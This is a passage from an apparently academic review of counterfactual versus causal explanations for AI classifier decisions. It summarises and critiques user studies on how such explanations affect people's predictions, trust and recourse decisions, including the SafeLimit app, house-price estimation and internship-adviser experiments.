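The two accounts would differ if the computer malfunctioned. If a memory fault changed C's deposit entry from 1 to 0, the computer would refuse the loan even though the function gives "approve" for C's form. The mathematical account can show that the refusal was a mistake, but explaining the refusal requires citing the fault that caused it. The fault might matter a great deal to C, but the lender would find it by checking the computer's records, not by using a different definition of counterfactual explanation.

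Whether Alex learns about his race depends on other choices: how many explanations he gets, which changes the program may consider, and what counts as superfluous. Someone who thinks classifiers are pure mathematics can require a complete list of explanations as easily as someone who thinks they contain causes. Calling the method causal doesn't determine whether he learns about it either, since Halpern's 2005 and 2015 definitions give different results for the variant in which another race would have halved the raise.

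Causal relations among the features change the advice, as the two target incomes in Beckers's loan example show. Baron and Buijsman both consider only the classifier, and the classifier does not determine which income the applicant should aim for.

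## What people learn from counterfactual and causal explanations

Only experiments can show what people learn from an explanation without causes, though philosophers can debate whether it is a real explanation. Researchers have measured how people rate explanations and how well they then do at a task that depends on those explanations. Baron warns that an explanation can feel satisfying without improving understanding, which is a good reason to keep the two measures separate.

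### "If" and "because"

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) used an app called SafeLimit, which judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time, and whether their stomach is full. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, such as that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units. Others read "causal" ones, such as that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units.

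Here, a causal explanation is any explanation that contains the word "because". Celar and Byrne use the term this way, as is usual in psychology, but note that AI researchers often reserve it for explanations based on a causal model.

The app is adapted from the one in *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022). To write an explanation, Warren and colleagues changed one feature of a case until the app's answer changed, then used that feature in both the "if" sentence and the "because" sentence. The feature is therefore a minimal changing set by itself. Since the app calculates its answer directly from the five entries, the feature is also a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. Both sentences name this same feature, so if people do better with one sentence than the other, this is evidence about wording, not about whether explanations need causes.

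According to a theory that Byrne helped develop, a counterfactual makes people think of two situations from the start, what happened and the alternative, while a "because" sentence initially makes them think only of what happened. In an eye-tracking study that Celar and Byrne cite, people who heard a counterfactual looked at pictures of both situations. Counterfactuals should therefore convey more than causal explanations but take more effort to understand.

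### Predicting the app's decisions

In each of Celar and Byrne's four experiments, participants read 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then saw 16 new cases without decisions or explanations. In two experiments they predicted the app's decision, and in the other two they imagined that the details were their own and chose whether to drive.

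Half the participants used an unfamiliar version called ChemSafe, which judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. It used the same cases with different labels, such as pH instead of units of alcohol. In the last two experiments, the researchers reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the app's. Guessing would match half the time.

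| Participants | App | Task | Match: alcohol | Match: chemicals | Did "if" sentences seem more helpful? | Did they improve the match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | correct | predict | 66% | 56% | yes | no |
| 173 | correct | decide for oneself | 63% | 57% | slightly (p = 0.068) | yes |
| 184 | reversed | predict | 42% | 52% | no | no |
| 186 | reversed | decide for oneself | 43% | 53% | no | no |

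Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

In the first experiment, participants found the counterfactuals more helpful but predicted no better with them (p = 0.71). The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference, but might have missed a small one. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either wording helped.

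The results for chemicals suggest that people learned little from either kind of explanation. ChemSafe is fictional, so its reversed rule was no less true than the original, yet participants matched the app only 52% to 57% of the time under both rules. With alcohol, they matched the reversed app less than half the time, probably because they relied on what they already knew about drinking. Prior knowledge may therefore also account for much of the 66% in the first experiment.

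Warren and colleagues randomly assigned 127 people to read counterfactuals, "because" sentences, or only the app's decision with no explanation. Participants guessed the app's answer in 40 cases, and after each guess they saw the correct answer, along with an explanation if their group received one. They then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. Finally, they rated the explanations and their trust in the app on two scales, each from 8 to 40.

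| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group that saw only decisions, but the "because" group didn't differ significantly from either. The counterfactual group's gain of 4.6 percentage points is fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. Some of that gain may come from extra information rather than wording, since being told that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4 gives people a number that "because he drank 4 units" leaves out.

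People who saw counterfactuals reported significantly higher satisfaction and trust than people who saw "because" sentences, but neither group differed significantly from people who saw no explanation. So the preference for counterfactuals may partly reflect how unsatisfying a sentence like "over the limit because they drank 4 units" is. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study of an app for insulin doses, in which people who saw contrastive rules felt they understood the system better but predicted its advice no better than people who saw no explanation.

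Whichever explanation they had read, participants improved between the two phases on questions about gender and stomach fullness, but not on those about weight, units or drinking time. Explanations based on numerical features, such as a target income, may therefore be harder to learn from than those based on yes-or-no features, such as having a guarantor.

### A null result for single counterfactuals

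A more recent experiment did not find the advantage over no explanation. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from a model that used ten features. The model was a regression model rather than a classifier, so its counterfactuals stated what would lower the predicted price by 50,000. One group saw counterfactuals with single feature values, another saw counterfactuals with ranges, a third saw SHAP feature-importance scores, and a fourth saw no explanation.

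For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction, along with an explanation if their group received one, and estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. The group with single counterfactuals also did better, but not significantly (p = 0.079).

Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior, but their evidence is weak. On a standardized scale, ranges reduced the error by 0.16 and single counterfactuals by 0.12, and the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. A result can be significant for one group and narrowly miss significance for another even if the groups barely differ.

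For the next 20 houses, participants first had to guess what the model would predict, and no group did better than the others. The explanations may have helped people use a prediction in front of them, but there was no sign that they taught them how the model works. Ranges are similar to the boxes around a counterfactual that Günther and colleagues recommend, so this result is a reason to test whether those boxes, which are mathematically reliable, also help people.

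In the last 30 cases, participants chose between the model's estimate and their own. Those who had seen ranges relied on the model more often, though not when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Relying on the model was sensible here because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether ranges would also make people rely on a bad one.

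### Deciding for oneself

Celar and Byrne's second experiment is the best evidence that counterfactuals lead to better decisions than "because" sentences. When participants imagined deciding whether they themselves should drive, or whether they should handle a chemical, those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals help more with personal decisions because people often use them to plan what to do next time.

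However, the advantage depended on whether it was safe to go ahead. People who had read counterfactuals made the right choice about 15 percentage points more often when it was safe, but about 8 points less often when it was unsafe. Celar and Byrne's explanation is that a sentence is more effective when it mentions a bad outcome, such as being over the limit. Counterfactuals do this in safe cases, and "because" sentences do it in unsafe ones.

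Another possible explanation is that counterfactuals made people more willing to drive, which would produce both differences. The overall improvement would then be misleading, because driving over the limit is a much worse mistake than taking a taxi unnecessarily. The sample also excluded 49 people with strong views, such as the belief that nobody should drive after even one drink, so the results may not apply to the most cautious drivers.

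### Mistaking the classifier's rule for a fact about the world

Wachter and colleagues' Capricorn example shows that a counterfactual can be true of a rule without implying anything about causes in the world, but readers may still infer such causes from it. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, using an imaginary program that predicts whether someone earns at least £30,000 a year.

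In their first experiment, 93 people considered how a friend called Tom could increase his salary. They judged nine features, some of which were plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree. Others were irrelevant, such as an office plant, or more likely to be results of a high salary, such as a penthouse apartment. The first of three groups didn't hear about the program. The second learned which features it used and that it predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The third also read a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the program would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

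Participants gave each feature two ratings from 0 to 100. The first, how strongly they expected people with the feature to earn more, measures belief in a correlation. The second, how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature in the hope of a higher salary, is meant to measure belief in a cause.

- Learning about the program and its prediction raised the ratings for correlation. Adding counterfactuals didn't raise them significantly further.
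- Learning about the program and its prediction didn't significantly change the recommendations, but adding counterfactuals raised them (p < 0.001).

The counterfactuals seem to have made people more willing to recommend useless actions without making them think the features were better predictors. The effect was fairly small, and it did not appear for education or for working in the public or private sector, perhaps because people already thought that these affect salary.

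A second experiment with 271 people repeated the comparison and gave half of each group a warning. The warning for those who read counterfactuals was that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe these correlations rather than what causes higher salaries. It lowered this group's recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction.

This correction was only partial. In this larger experiment, people who had read counterfactuals still recommended the actions more strongly after the warning than people who had never heard of the program. Seeing the prediction alone also raised recommendations, and the warning didn't significantly lower them for people who had seen no counterfactuals.

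These results support only a particular kind of causal definition. If the program's answer changes when someone enters an office plant, the plant is a cause of that answer under Halpern's 2015 definition too. To exclude the plant, an explanation would have to cite only causes of the real outcome, as in improvement-focused recourse. But that restriction would also hide the silly rule from someone contesting the decision.

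The experiment didn't test "because" sentences or feature scores, so it also doesn't show that counterfactuals are worse in this respect than other explanations. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, raise a similar worry about SHAP. They gave counsellors at a public employment service a model that predicts long-term unemployment, and gave some of them SHAP explanations too. They argue that an explanation can draw attention to a feature that conflicts with what a counsellor already believes, and lead the counsellor to attribute too much to it.

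### What people like

Preferences also depend on the situation. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in automated rooms, such as a speaker that turns itself on. For each scene, they ranked a "because" explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. Neither kind was a clear favourite. People tended to prefer "because" explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change something. On a five-point scale, they rated the language of "because" explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94), but the content of counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53).

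In this study, the two explanations sometimes cited different factors. In one scene, the causal explanation was that the lights were at 70% because only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual explanation was that they would have been at 100% if a device had been connected to the projector. This is closer to comparing two definitions than just changing the wording would be, because the causal explanation gives the conditions that triggered a rule and the counterfactual one gives a change that would trigger a different rule. But the researchers recruited a small sample through personal contacts and didn't measure what participants had learned.

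Benchmarks that score explanations by distance also don't always match people's preferences. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the closest counterfactual in only 64% of cases. One reason may be that people and designers disagree about how much effort a change takes. The researchers then studied how 41 people judged realistic credit applications over two days, and built a model of their choices that predicted the preferred counterfactual 84% of the time. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared a wider set of standard scores with people's ratings on three datasets and found that the correlations were generally weak and varied widely between datasets.

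### Acting on the advice

For someone who wants a loan, the best test of an explanation is whether it helps them get one. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) came closest to this test. Participants acted as career advisers for students whom a classifier had rejected for internships. The classifier used ratings of four skills, and the advisers chose courses to improve them. Advisers tried to get each student accepted as soon as possible and earned a bonus for faster success.

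Each adviser worked with two kinds of feedback. A counterfactual listed specific improvements that would have led to acceptance. A list of "reason codes", like those that American lenders use, ranked the three most important skills but did not include how much to improve them. The researchers also varied the timetable, which the classifier did not take into account. The courses in the counterfactual took two semesters in half the cases and three in the rest, where another combination would have taken two.

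In the first experiment, with 100 participants, counterfactuals and reason codes led to similar acceptance rates. When the timetable didn't suit the counterfactual, advisers who had reason codes got students accepted sooner. Most advisers who described using counterfactuals concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those using reason codes more often considered speed too. In a later experiment with 102 participants, two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes, but students still waited longer when the timetable was unsuitable. Participants liked reason codes least in every experiment.

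This is good evidence for giving people more than one option, and against judging explanations by popularity. It doesn't favour causal definitions, because improving one skill had no effect on the others. Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse would have recommended the same courses as a nearest-change explanation that used the same measure of effort, and would have missed the timetable for the same reason.

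None of these experiments gave people advice based on a causal model of how the features affect one another. Karimi and colleagues' loan example could be used to test such advice. One group would get the nearest-change advice to save more, and a second group would get the causal advice to get a raise and keep saving the same share of their salary. Participants would then manage a simulated budget for a few years and apply for the loan again. The experiment could also show how many people in the second group forget to keep saving, the mistake Beckers wanted explanations to prevent.
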